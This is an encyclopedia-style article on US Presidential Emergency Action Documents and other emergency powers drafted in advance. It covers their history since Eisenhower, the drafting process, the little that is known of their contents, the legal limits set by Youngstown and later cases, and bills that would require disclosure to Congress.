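# Presidential Emergency Action Documents and other emergency powers drafted in advance

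## What it means to write emergency measures in advance

Emergency powers are the exceptional powers a government uses in a war, a disaster or another crisis, for example to detain people, freeze assets, ration fuel or take over an industry. Governments often write the legal texts for using these powers well before a crisis. The United States has kept secret drafts since the Eisenhower administration, which wrote Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs) to prepare for nuclear attack. These are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress. A president can sign them as soon as the crisis comes, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Other texts written in advance deal with terrorism or fuel shortages, and recent proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would create standing powers over artificial intelligence.

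### Why draft before the crisis

A US executive order, a written directive from the president, normally takes some time to produce. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, describes the usual process. An official writes a first draft, and the White House budget office circulates it to interested agencies. Arguments over wording commonly lead to at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. The text then goes to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows, and then to the president. OLC is a small office that reviews every executive order before its release, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance* provides for 39 attorneys there.

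None of this works if the people involved are dead, scattered or out of contact. Ronald Reagan's November 1988 order, *Assignment of Emergency Preparedness Responsibilities* (Federal Register, 1988), includes "a massive nuclear attack" among the emergencies to plan for. Its stated reason is continuity of government, meaning a government's ability to keep working after an attack or disaster that disables its normal operation. The U.S. Department of Justice describes PEADs as "pre-coordinated legal documents", meaning that consultation and legal review take place before the crisis.

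A president can also skip the usual process for issuing an order, which rests on a 1962 order by John F. Kennedy that carries no penalty for non-compliance. Richards cites a *New York Times* report that Donald Trump signed his first order suspending entry from certain countries, in January 2017, "with little or no legal review". Trump could have waited for a review. A president responding to an attack may not be able to, but if the order was drafted in advance, a lawyer has at least already looked at it.

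Legislatures can be slower still. Congress told the executive branch in 1975 to submit a standby plan for rationing gasoline, and more than four years passed before one got through. President Carter (1979) recalled the instruction in *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan*, when the Senate approved a plan. The House rejected that plan on 10 May 1979 by 246 votes to 159, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 128* (1979). Congress then changed the procedure so that a plan would stand unless both houses rejected it. A second plan got through at the end of July 1980, with a House margin of 209 to 205, as The Michigan Daily's *Standby gas plan survives challenge* (1980) reported.

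A legislature in the middle of a severe shortage would probably have acted faster, but not necessarily better. The League of Conservation Voters' *Gasoline Rationing* (1979), a campaign group's commentary on that year's votes, argued that people would be less willing to accept drastic false solutions uncritically in a panic if a plan were already in place.

### Four forms of advance drafting

An unsigned executive order is a directive that lacks only a signature. PEADs are the main American example, though some are proclamations or messages to Congress.

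A standby bill is a draft statute that a government keeps ready to put before the legislature, and it has no force until the legislature enacts it. In February 2011 the British Home Office published two of these, the *Draft Detention of Terrorist Suspects (temporary extension) Bills* (2011), which Parliament could pass if the 14-day limit on holding terrorist suspects without charge ever proved too short.

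A standing statute is already law, but nobody may use the standby powers it contains until a stated condition exists, usually a declaration of emergency. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, for instance, a US president can freeze assets after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that a national emergency declaration makes more than 120 legal provisions available.

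The remaining form is a detailed plan that the legislature has approved beforehand, as Congress did with the gasoline rationing scheme of 1980. It differs from a standing statute mostly in how much the legislature sees. A statute may grant a broad power and let the president decide how to use it, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980) specified for members of Congress who would get ration rights, on what basis, and which users would have priority.

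Governments combine these forms. A president usually declares an emergency under a standing statute by executive order or proclamation, and an official can write either document in advance too.

### Orders, proclamations and statutes

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. Executive orders and proclamations come from the president alone and differ little from each other. According to a 1957 congressional description reproduced in Jenkins Law Library's *What Are Executive Orders and Presidential Proclamations* (2025), executive orders generally govern the actions of officials and agencies, while proclamations tend to address private parties. Richards finds no clear substantive difference beyond the title, except that a statute sometimes requires a particular form. American immigration law, for example, lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners "by proclamation".

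The source of the power matters much more. An order has legal effect only if the president already holds the power it uses, either from the Constitution or from an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The Supreme Court struck the order down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for labour disputes. The order would have failed in the same way even if Truman's lawyers had drafted it carefully years earlier.

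In April 2020, Trump wanted meat and poultry plants to keep running through the COVID-19 pandemic, an aim close to Truman's. But Trump could cite the Defense Production Act, which lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. That power extends to the general civilian market once the president finds that a material is scarce, critical and otherwise unobtainable in the amounts defence requires. Trump found that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria and directed the agriculture secretary to act. A challenger could still have argued that the order went further than the Act allows, but that dispute would have been narrower than the one Truman lost.

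Real cases are not always as clear as these two. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, which later courts have followed more than the majority's, describes presidential power as strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. Where Congress has said nothing, there is a "zone of twilight" in which Jackson thought the outcome would probably depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theory. Those imperatives are most pressing in an emergency, so whether an order written for this zone is upheld will depend partly on how a court sees the crisis. *National Emergency Powers* (Relyea 2004) lists presidents' own assumptions about what the Constitution permits among the sources of emergency power. Congress can also approve an order after it is issued, as the Supreme Court held it had done with Warren Harding's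 1923 order creating an oil reserve in Alaska.

Even in these murkier cases, an order's authority comes from the Constitution or from Congress. Drafting the order in advance saves time but adds no power. A standing statute does create power, so its wording deserves closer attention than that of any order issued under it. A standby bill creates no power until the legislature passes it and it becomes an ordinary statute.

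### Five questions

These instruments differ in who drafted them, what triggers them, how soon they take effect, who can check them, and how they end. The 1980 rationing plan is a convenient first case because its published text covers most of these points.

The drafter decides which options are available in an emergency, since few people will have time to write alternatives then. Energy Department officials wrote the rationing plan, but they changed it in response to over 1,300 written comments and more than 200 speakers in six cities. Only people with clearance to read a classified draft can comment on it.

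The trigger is the event or finding that must exist before anyone may use the power. For rationing, it was mainly a 20 percent shortfall in gasoline and similar fuels, measured against normal demand and lasting at least 30 days. The shortfall also had to be one that other energy powers could not manage and that would do major harm to health, safety or the economy. This trigger was unusually exact, although the president determined whether it had been met. The trigger for a second British standby bill, on restrictions for terrorist suspects, was much looser. The government meant to introduce the bill in "exceptional circumstances" that it could not manage by other means, and the parliamentary committee that reported on the bill complained that its purpose was unclear.

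The UK Parliament's *Report on the Draft Enhanced Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill* (2012) illustrates a general difficulty with defining in advance when an emergency power can be used. An exact trigger may not fit the crisis that arrives, while a vague one lets the person who wants the power decide whether it has been met. Congress left some flexibility in the rationing law by allowing a president to ask it to waive the required finding.

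A president's signature can bring an order into legal force at once, but putting it into practice can take longer. The Energy Department expected to need several more months of work before it could ration anything, because the rationing plan left many details to later rules.

Checks can come before, during or after the use of a power. Congress had 30 days to reject the rationing plan, and the president had to notify Congress again before starting rationing. Courts mostly review a power after it is used, and on limited grounds. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow direct review of a president's own actions, so lawsuits over executive orders are usually about whether the law permits the result, and rarely about how carefully the order was drafted.

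A president can revoke an executive order, including a predecessor's, and Congress can nullify one that relies on power it delegated. Some powers have a sunset, a date on which they lapse unless someone renews them. Others last for years, such as the national emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of September 2001, which was still in effect when the Brennan Center wrote about it in 2022. Powers can also lapse too soon. At the U.S. House of Representatives' *1980 standby gasoline rationing plan* (1980) hearings, the chairman noted that the authority to ration might expire before the department was ready to use it.

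### Readiness and accountability

The best argument for advance drafting is that it can produce more scrutiny than emergency lawmaking does. Brokenshire (2011), writing as a British minister to Parliament's human rights committee, said that the government hoped never to need its second terrorism draft but wanted members to comment while there was time to change it. That argument holds only if the drafts are published. *What Are PEADs and Why They Aren’t Scary*, from the Mississippi Law Journal, defends the secret American drafts as "just good planning" for predictable disasters. Good planning is a reason to have the drafts but not much of a reason to keep them from Congress. The Brennan Center has found no evidence that the relevant committees have ever seen them.

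Emergency powers written in advance can be worrying even when they are public. American emergency statutes were public in 1973, when a special committee of the U.S. Senate warned that together they gave enough authority to govern the country outside normal constitutional processes. The committee objected that the laws did not provide for congressional oversight or give Congress a way to end the emergencies that had brought them into use. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976.

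UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on pre-charge detention* (2011) records that a committee of peers and MPs judged Britain's draft detention bills unsatisfactory and unreliable, even though they seem accountable because ministers would get nothing without a vote. Parliament might be in recess or dissolved when the police needed the extra days. If it was sitting, ministers could hardly explain why they needed the bill without prejudicing the trials of people already under arrest. Members could examine the wording years ahead, but not the facts that would justify using it. The committee preferred to let a minister extend the limit by order, with the attorney general's agreement, an independent review and a judge's decision in each case. The minister would then answer to Parliament later.

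The government accepted part of this. According to Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2011), a minister proposed an urgent order-making power in October 2011, for use only while Parliament was dissolved or before the Queen's Speech that followed. This power closed the gap in readiness by letting a minister act when there was no sitting Parliament to ask.

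## Presidential Emergency Action Documents: what is known of them

No PEAD has ever become public, and no president is known to have signed one. Outsiders have to rely on related paperwork: letters about the drafts, distribution lists, progress reports, and the slips archivists leave where they have removed a classified page. The Brennan Center, which requests these papers under the Freedom of Information Act, calls the public record "scant". The record gives a fairly detailed account of how officials produce PEADs and a less complete one of what the drafts contained in the 1960s. Claims about the present texts rest mostly on former officials' recollections and on inference.

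A February 2000 manual from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which produces and distributes the copies, defines PEADs as the final drafts of presidential messages, proposed legislation, proclamations and other formal documents, to be issued in a national emergency that the president has declared. The definition includes the cover sheets that the Justice Department addresses to the president. The Office of Legal Counsel's *FY 2018 Performance Budget* instead describes a PEAD as carrying out a presidential decision or passing on a presidential request when an emergency disrupts the normal processes of government or legislation. Neither the declaration nor the disruption is a legal trigger. The trigger for a particular draft would be in its own text or in the statute it relies on.

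### The first drafts, 1958 to 1978

The FBI's *Presidential Emergency Action Documents, Pre-Positioning Program* (2016) contains an early account of the Eisenhower administration's drafts. It is a file of internal memoranda that the bureau released with most of the pages missing. On 26 June 1958 officials met in the Executive Office Building to hear about the new programme. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, told them that the president had approved the eight documents issued so far but was not binding himself to take the actions in them.

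In September 1958 the Justice Department asked the FBI to comment on three more proposed proclamations, numbered 42, 69 and 70. These numbers suggest a much longer list than the eight that Eisenhower had approved, unless the numbering had gaps.

Six of the eight approved documents concerned the FBI. The bureau kept one set at headquarters and another at Quantico in Virginia, where its leaders would move in an attack. The documents came with a list of code words for use in an emergency. An FBI official advised sending the documents and the code list to Quantico in separate vehicles, keeping them in separate cabinets there, and checking them twice a year.

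The White House's *Procedures for presidential actions and documents* (1959) tied the drafts to a wider Federal Emergency Plan. Emergency actions under the plan would set national policies, assign responsibilities and delegate authority, some of it to agencies that did not yet exist. In a 2010 law review article on the Eisenhower plans, Matthew Conaty described an Office of Censorship, a National Manpower Agency and a National Food Agency. Businessmen and cabinet secretaries would have run these agencies, which were to start work on the day of a nuclear attack. The plans would have let them requisition private property, but did not define exactly what the agencies would do or how long they would last.

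Keeping the copies current proved difficult. The FBI received a new set in November 1962, with few changes other than those resulting from a reorganisation of the civil defence office, and the government stopped issuing code lists. The set stayed at Quantico for nine years. In December 1971 an FBI official noted that some PEADs had changed since 1962 and that the bureau had not received all the changes, so the orders at Quantico might have been out of date if an attack had come in 1970. The bureau did have a summary in the government's plan for a crippling nuclear attack.

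One of the replacement copies was numbered 401, so the government had probably printed several hundred sets of the secret texts by then. Another review followed in 1978, under Jimmy Carter. The White House budget office and the Federal Preparedness Agency asked the FBI to suggest changes to every draft in which it had a main or supporting role, and the bureau gave its divisions about two weeks to reply.

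### PEAD 6 and the Security Index

More is known about PEAD 6 than about almost any other early draft because the FBI wanted to use it to arrest everyone on its Security Index at once in a national emergency. The arrests were meant to prevent sabotage, espionage or insurrection. The bureau kept the index for years, and Patrick Thronson put the number of names at 10,000 in a 2013 law review article.

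In the late 1960s an FBI memorandum recommended a "Priority Apprehension Program", which would rank the people on the index by how dangerous they were. Its author noted that the government had recently amended the definition of a dangerous person in a "new" PEAD 6 to include "terrorists or persons who would interfere with Government operation and defense effort". Later accounts cite *Hobson v. Brennan*, a 1986 federal court decision in a lawsuit over FBI operations against activists, for this wording.

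The second half of that phrase is so broad that it could plausibly cover the organiser of a rail strike or of a protest outside a draft board. The memorandum also suggests that a PEAD can influence what officials do even if no president has signed it. PEAD 6 had no legal force, and nobody outside the government could read it, yet FBI officials were using its definition in peacetime to decide whom they would arrest first.

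Accounts differ on the date of the memorandum. Some give 1968, but a blog post, *Presidential Emergency Action Documents* (2020), carries an image whose filename describes a 1967 memo on the subject by William Sullivan, the head of the FBI's domestic intelligence division. An FBI letter of 5 December 1967 does refer to a memorandum about PEADs that Sullivan wrote the day before. But that letter was a reply to the Justice Department, which had asked whether three drafts were still adequate and current. The FBI file also refers to further letters to the department about PEADs in January and March 1968, so the revision was still under discussion then. The disputed memorandum describes an amendment in a new PEAD as recent, which fits 1968 better. The 1967 date probably belongs to Sullivan's earlier memorandum, but the released pages include neither document, so they cannot confirm this.

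In the December 1967 letter, the FBI, which would have carried out the orders, told the Justice Department that the three drafts were adequate for their purpose. It offered no view on whether their language was constitutional, since that was for the department's lawyers to judge.

### From agency draft to signature

OLC prepared the present series in 1989, according to the office's budget text. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2018) holds drafts for various possible events, along with cover sheets and notes about classification. The Reagan administration had similar papers. *Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)* (2024), a guide to the Reagan Library's holdings, lists a binder of FEMA "Standby Emergency Documents" in the White House counsel's files.

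A PEAD usually starts with the agency that knows the subject. The most useful source on this is a November 2007 table in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Continuity Emergency Documents* (2022), a folder from the White House counsel's office. The table has no titles, but it gives a code and a responsible agency for each of 52 drafts, in groups lettered A to G:

- The White House and OLC handled all of group A and most of group B themselves. The Justice Department had one of the remaining B drafts and shared the other with the Defense Department.
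- The National Archives had both drafts in group C.
- Group D was the largest, with 15 drafts. Most belonged to economic departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Energy.
- Group E went mainly to the State Department and Treasury.
- The Defense Department had a part in all but one of the 13 drafts in groups F and G, usually alongside Justice, Transportation or another civilian department.

Some of the contents can be guessed from the codes. The Energy Department's four drafts presumably deal with fuel or electricity. The National Archives publishes the *Federal Register*, where executive orders appear, and the Brennan Center lists suspending the *Register* among the known contents of past PEADs. Group C may therefore be about how the government would publish its orders in a crisis.

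OLC reviews the agency's text next. Its lawyers do their own legal research, check the work of other agencies' lawyers and reconcile the comments. They consider whether the draft deals adequately with the emergency as well as whether it is legal. The text then goes to the White House, where in the 2000s the National Security Council staff, the White House counsel and the vice president's office could comment.

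Reviewing a draft can take years. A Treasury draft coded D-501 went to the White House in September 2005. Treasury and the Federal Reserve revised it in January 2007, and it went back to the White House in April. The vice president's office commented within a week, and Treasury received the comments by classified email and then approved the result. At the end of October, a contractor still had to make small final changes before FEMA could distribute it.

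A finished draft is a small bundle of papers, typically a summary of a page or two, an executive order of two to four pages, and a longer set of comments. The archivists' slips in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Draft Presidential Emergency Action Documents* (2022) record the length of many of the items they removed. One bundle contained both a proclamation and an order, and several of the energy drafts included a second version of the order. The summary is probably the cover sheet in FEMA's definition, which a president might read in a crisis before signing the order.

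FEMA prints and distributes the drafts. In November 2006 it sent the first 12 revised PEADs to 45 departments and agencies. The recipients included the White House Situation Room and FEMA operations centres in Washington State, Texas, Colorado, Massachusetts and Georgia, so that copies would survive the loss of the capital. Under FEMA's manual, a PEAD stays on file until a newer one replaces it or it becomes obsolete.

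The president's signing of a document is the least documented step. In its December 2008 letter delivering the revised set, OLC approved the drafts "as to form and general legality". It added that if a president wanted to issue one, having the draft ready would help OLC quickly review whether it was lawful in the particular circumstances. OLC evidently expected to review a draft once in general terms and again when the circumstances were known. No public document requires a president to wait for the second review, and there might be nobody available to do it in the kind of attack the drafts were first written for.

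The full set of PEADs is classified Secret, but an individual PEAD becomes unclassified once the president signs it. Archivists have withheld the written procedure for processing signed PEADs. A signed PEAD would be an unclassified order or proclamation like any other, so the government could publish it without identifying it as a PEAD. The Brennan Center states that no president has ever used one, which may well be true but would be hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the drafts contain sunset clauses.

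### The Bush administration's review

The review that produced most of these records began after the attacks of September 2001. In a memo to the general counsels of the main departments on 27 May 2004, David Leitch, the deputy White House counsel, called the update "an urgent and compelling security effort" and predicted that agencies would need new PEADs for new issues (George W. Bush Presidential Library, *PEADs (Presidential Emergency Action Documents)*, 2022). Bill Clinton had ordered that the drafts be reviewed in Presidential Decision Directive 67, issued in 1998.

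Leitch also asked each department to update a separate binder of the emergency powers its head could use, and to send copies to FEMA, OLC and the White House. PEADs are therefore only the presidential part of a larger set of material prepared for emergencies.

The review took more than four and a half years, about as long as the executive branch and Congress needed to settle on a gasoline rationing plan in the 1970s. By December 2006 the Justice Department had cleared 39 of 52 drafts, but only the 12 that FEMA had distributed were complete. Eleven months later it had cleared 44, and 20 were complete. Most of the delay was at the White House, where 24 drafts were under review. The Energy Department's four drafts had been there since March 2005. OLC sent over the finished set on 19 December 2008, a month before Bush left office.

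The number of drafts also grew. The status reports of 2006 and 2007 cover 48 original PEADs and four new ones. The Brennan Center counts eight additions by the end of the review, for a total of 56, so four more would have been added in its final year. In its budget request for fiscal 2018, the Justice Department likewise told Congress that OLC was reviewing "approximately 56 documents". None of the released papers indicates that the Bush administration withdrew any.

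The Bush library gave the Brennan Center more than 500 pages on this review and withheld another 6,000 in full as classified. The released pages include almost nothing from the drafts, but the Brennan Center reconstructed the subjects of a few PEADs from the officials' questions, names of statutes and remarks about delays in those pages.

**Communications.** The evidence is best for a draft based on section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets a president take over or close communications facilities in wartime and some other emergencies. The released papers include a list of questions headed "Section 706 PEAD Review". Officials asked when and why a president would use the section, and whether different situations needed different PEADs. They also asked whether the director of the White House science office, who would exercise the powers, could decide not to use them after the president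 signed the document, and whether the president would still need to issue a proclamation under the National Emergencies Act. The draft seems to have existed before Bush took office, but the officials responsible for it did not know exactly what signing it would do.

The Brennan Center found signs that the administration later added three more drafts on communications. If it did, these may be three of the four drafts added in the final year, and officials probably wrote them because they had decided to have separate documents for separate situations.

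An official on the National Security Council staff described the statute in a handwritten note as "very broad". The Brennan Center worries that a president could read a law about "wire communication" as covering the internet, and so claim the power to shut much of it down. The notes do not show that any draft applied the statute to the internet.

**Detention.** A White House memo of June 2008, which the Brennan Center quotes, said that the Office of Legal Counsel was still revising a Justice Department PEAD "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion". The Court had decided *Boumediene v. Bush* that month, recognising that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay had a constitutional right to challenge their detention in court. The Brennan Center concludes that the draft dealt with suspending habeas corpus, a detainee's right to have a judge decide whether the detention is lawful.

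The memo very likely refers to the *Boumediene* decision. Whether the draft suspended habeas corpus is less certain, because a draft that merely authorised detention would also have needed revision after *Boumediene*. It is safer to conclude that a PEAD about detention still existed in 2008. In the November 2007 table, B-202 is the only draft that belongs to the Justice Department alone, and the vice president's office was still reviewing it. It is therefore a plausible candidate for the draft in the memo, although the table does not show its subject. The revised version's provisions are unknown.

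**Travel and other powers.** Some papers highlight a 1978 law that lets the government restrict the use of passports because of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travellers. Presidents have used it openly to ban travel to Lebanon, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, so a PEAD that relied on it might be ordinary or might go much further. Other papers, in connection with one or more PEADs, cite the national emergency that Bush declared after the September 2001 attacks. This suggests that some drafts use powers Congress has already granted. According to the Brennan Center, certain early drafts relied instead on broad claims about the president's inherent authority.

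William Arkin, a national security writer who examined the release, thought it related mainly to civilian agencies. He suggested that officials would have discussed the military side at a higher classification. The table partly supports his view. The Defense Department has a role in 15 of the 52 drafts, but in most of them it shares responsibility with a civilian department, and the table doesn't indicate that any draft concerns combat or the command of forces. If Arkin is right, 56 is only the number of PEADs in the Secret set, and there could be others.

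### What past drafts contained

Somewhat more evidence is available for earlier decades. The Brennan Center refers to official reports from the 1960s that attribute four measures to PEADs: suspending habeas corpus, detaining "dangerous persons", censoring the news media and preventing international travel. Its overview has a longer list, drawn from documents that discuss PEADs, but does not give a source for each item.

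| Measure | Evidence | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of "dangerous persons" | FBI memorandum on PEAD 6; official reports cited by the Brennan Center | 1960s |
| Suspension of habeas corpus | Official reports cited by the Brennan Center; by inference, the White House memo on a Justice Department draft | 1960s; 2008 |
| Censorship of news | Official reports cited by the Brennan Center | 1960s |
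| Limits on passports and foreign travel | Official reports cited by the Brennan Center; the passport law highlighted in the Bush review | 1960s; 2004 to 2008 |
| Control of communications | Officials' questions about the section 706 draft | Bush review |
| Search and seizure under a general warrant, which need not name a person or place | The Brennan Center's list | Not given |
| Martial law, military areas, a declared state of war, suspension of the *Federal Register* | The Brennan Center's list | Not given |

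The evidence for the harshest measures is either the oldest or undated. The list describes drafts from different periods, and the measures may never all have been in the file at the same time. It also leaves out more mundane drafts. Judging by the agencies responsible for them, many of the drafts from the 2000s concerned money, energy, trade, transport and the federal workforce. Campaigners have had little reason to write about these, but they may well be the PEADs a president would be most likely to need.

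Some of the old measures could have survived every revision. OLC's lawyers update the drafts to reflect current law, which should have removed anything plainly unlawful, but only by OLC's own reading of the president's powers, which could be wrong.

### Claims about the drafts today

OLC began another update in fiscal 2012, and the fiscal 2018 budget request described it as still under way. No outcome is public. Since then most of the new information has come from people outside the process or long retired from it.

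Wider press interest dates from March 2020, when Donald Trump told reporters that he had the right to do "a lot of things that people don't even know about". He did not mention PEADs, but Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center linked his remark to them in a newspaper article the following month. Several former officials and senators then spoke about what they knew.

One of them was Joel McCleary, who had worked in the Carter White House. He returned to the subject in August 2026 in an interview with the journalist Seymour Hersh. According to Raw Story's *Stephen Miller’s ‘extraordinary secret powers’ alarm ex-White House insider* (2026), he warned that little-known powers would "essentially" let the Trump administration "upend the Constitution". But Carter left office in 1981, eight years before OLC prepared the present series. If McCleary's direct knowledge comes from his time in the White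 House, it is of documents OLC has since replaced.

Two more warnings had appeared by the midterm elections. Abramsky (2026), in *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*, reported two Washington insiders' fears about what might happen if Trump declared a national emergency and put the PEADs into effect. Jaco (2026), in *The Documents That Could Change History in the Next Month*, went further and attributed the newest drafts to Trump's senior aides or people working for them, but he gave no source for this and got the name of the documents wrong. It is quite possible that the administration has rewritten some PEADs, since a president can have them revised at any time without telling anyone, but there is no public evidence that it has. Jaco's commentary appeared on 3 November 2026, the day of the elections, and there have been no reports since then of Trump signing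 a PEAD.

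## Whether the secret drafts are lawful and who can check them

A signed PEAD, like any other order, would be lawful only if the Constitution or an act of Congress authorized it. Nobody outside the government can check this for the present drafts, because that depends on their wording, which is secret. But outsiders know several of the subjects that past drafts covered, and the law on those subjects is public.

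### The steel seizure case

The leading case is still *Youngstown*. Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills on 8 April 1952, hours before the steelworkers were due to strike. His lawyers argued that a president has inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe, and that losing steel production in wartime would be one. The Supreme Court rejected the argument on 2 June by six votes to three, and Truman gave the mills back.

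Justice Jackson's concurring opinion specifies which powers a president can draw on in each of three situations:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has the powers of the office plus everything Congress can delegate. A court will normally uphold the order unless the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- Congress has said nothing. In this zone of twilight the president has only the powers of the office, and Congress may share them.
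- The act conflicts with Congress's will. The president keeps only the powers of the office minus any that Congress has over the subject, and wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against Congress's will because three statutes set out other ways to take over property and Truman had used none of them.

Jackson was also wary of emergency powers in general. The framers made only one express provision for a crisis, the clause on suspending habeas corpus, and he guessed that they feared such powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". After looking at Germany, France and Britain, he concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when they are controlled by someone other than the executive who uses them.

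### Detention, habeas corpus and communications

A draft that ordered the detention of American citizens would probably be unlawful today. In the 1960s, a statute might have authorized it. The Emergency Detention Act of 1950 let the government hold people who would probably commit espionage or sabotage, once the president had declared an internal security emergency. PEAD 6 seems to have gone further than that law, since it also defined people who would interfere with the operation of government as dangerous. In 1971 Congress repealed the 1950 law and passed the Non-Detention Act, which forbids the government to imprison or detain a citizen except under an act of Congress.

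A president might get around this ban by relying on another act of Congress. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), five justices accepted that Congress's 2001 authorisation to use military force covered the detention of a citizen captured in Afghanistan, though the Court also gave him the right to contest the facts. That precedent would do much less to justify detaining people arrested at home for organising a strike. A president might also claim that the ban does not apply in an extreme emergency. Winer (2026) points out in *Emergency Planning* that Tom Railsback, the House sponsor of the 1971 repeal, said in debate that it would not extend to martial law in a true emergency. But Congress did not write that exception into the statute, and courts usually give one member's remark little weight against clear text.

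The Non-Detention Act protects only citizens. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain nationals of a hostile country during a declared war or an invasion, so a draft order to detain only those nationals could be lawful.

The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus only "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion" when public safety requires it, and the clause appears in the article on Congress's powers. Most judges and scholars have concluded that only Congress can suspend the writ. Abraham Lincoln suspended it on his own authority in 1861, and Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that he could not. Lincoln ignored the ruling, and Congress passed a law authorising suspension two years later.

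A PEAD on suspending habeas corpus could still be lawful, depending on its form. FEMA's definition covers messages to Congress and proposed legislation as well as orders. Under the usual reading of the Constitution, a draft bill asking Congress to suspend the writ would be lawful, but a proclamation suspending it on the president's signature would not. The public record does not show which form the 1960s drafts took.

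Communications are the easiest of the three for a president because Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. To do the same to wire communication, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress has therefore authorised an order closing telephone networks during a war, but the same order during domestic riots would probably conflict with the limit Congress set. Even an authorised order could violate the First Amendment, for example by closing only the stations that criticised the government.

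Whether a communications draft is lawful could therefore depend on the crisis, which may be why OLC wanted to review the circumstances again before a president issued a PEAD.

### When a court could rule

Federal courts only decide disputes between parties, so nobody can ask them for advice on whether a draft would be lawful. A challenger has to show an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by lawyers, journalists and campaigners against a foreign surveillance law because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Someone who suspected that a PEAD provided for their arrest would have the same problem showing that the government would arrest them, and could not quote the secret draft as evidence.

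A lawsuit becomes realistic once the president has signed the order and agencies have begun to act on it. Winer, a former State Department official, expects that agencies would act broadly before any judge had ruled. He cites investigative reporting on more than 170 cases in 2025 in which immigration agents unlawfully detained US citizens, sometimes for days and without prompt access to a lawyer. None of these cases involved a PEAD, but they show that agents can detain people much faster than anyone can correct an unlawful detention.

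How long an unlawful order would last depends heavily on the crisis. In January 2017 a federal judge in Brooklyn blocked deportations under Trump's order restricting entry to the country the day after he signed it. In 1952 a district judge ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills within three weeks, but higher courts let the government keep the mills for another five weeks while it appealed. In July 1942 Mitsuye Endo, one of about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry whom the government had removed from the West Coast, asked a court to release her. The Supreme Court ruled in December 1944 that the government could not hold a citizen it admitted was loyal. Of these cases, Endo's most resembles a challenge to a detention PEAD, and it took by far the longest.

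After a nuclear attack, there might be no court sitting. Suspending habeas corpus would also remove the procedure detainees normally use to get before a judge, although a court could probably still decide whether the suspension was valid.

Winer suggests that the president's opponents address this problem by drafting their own documents in advance. State attorneys general could write their complaints, choose the courts and agree on who will file what. This would shorten the delay, but they would have to write the complaints without seeing the order they meant to challenge.

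### The argument over secrecy

Elizabeth Goitein and her colleagues at the Brennan Center object mainly to the lack of oversight. Nobody outside the executive branch can tell whether its lawyers have kept the drafts within the law, and Congress can hardly legislate against a claim of power it has never seen. A defender could rightly reply that the drafts do nothing until a president signs them, and that a president determined to abuse the office could have a new order written in an afternoon. But a new order has to pass through people who might object to it or leak it, while most of the people who reviewed a PEAD approved it years earlier, perhaps for a different president and with an imagined crisis in mind.

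Winer is more concerned with what happens after a president signs one of the documents. He describes PEADs as a mechanism that a president could use to override legal constraints. This overstates their legal effect, because drafting an order in advance gives the president no additional power. His claim that officials would carry out a signed order first and consider its legality later is more convincing.

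Defenders of PEADs usually argue that the documents are ordinary contingency planning, and that keeping them secret stops an enemy from learning how the country would respond. They add that Congress knows PEADs exist, since it pays for their revision, and that existing laws already limit their contents, such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of federal troops as police.

These points justify withholding the drafts from the public, but not from Congress. Members who approve OLC's budget learn little more than the number of drafts under revision, and a statutory limit is less effective when only the president's lawyers check whether the drafts comply with it.

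No law requires the president to report PEADs to Congress in the way the National Security Act requires for covert actions, which are among the government's most sensitive secrets. A president who wants to carry out a covert action, such as secretly arming a foreign group, must approve it in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees, normally before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. A president who gives no prior notice must still inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

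The difference might be justified because a covert action is a decision, whereas an unsigned draft is closer to confidential advice, which presidents have long been able to protect. That would reasonably describe a text that Treasury and the White House were still arguing over. It fits a finished PEAD less well, since the government has approved the text and sent copies to dozens of departments and agencies.

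### Bills to show the drafts to Congress

In 2020 Senator Edward Markey introduced the Restraint of Executive In Governing Nation (REIGN) Act, which would have required presidents to give PEADs to congressional committees. It did not pass. In December 2021 the House voted 220 to 208 to pass the Protecting Our Democracy Act, a package of limits on presidential power that included a similar requirement. The Senate never voted on the package.

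Jamie Raskin, a Democrat from Maryland, introduced a new version, the House of Representatives' *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2026), as H.R. 8831 on 14 May 2026. It has more than 90 co-sponsors and went to nine committees, with no later action listed. Section 2263 deals with PEADs. In the House of Representatives draft of March 2026, it would give the president 15 days after enactment to hand over every existing PEAD, and 30 days after the approval process ends to hand over any new or revised one.

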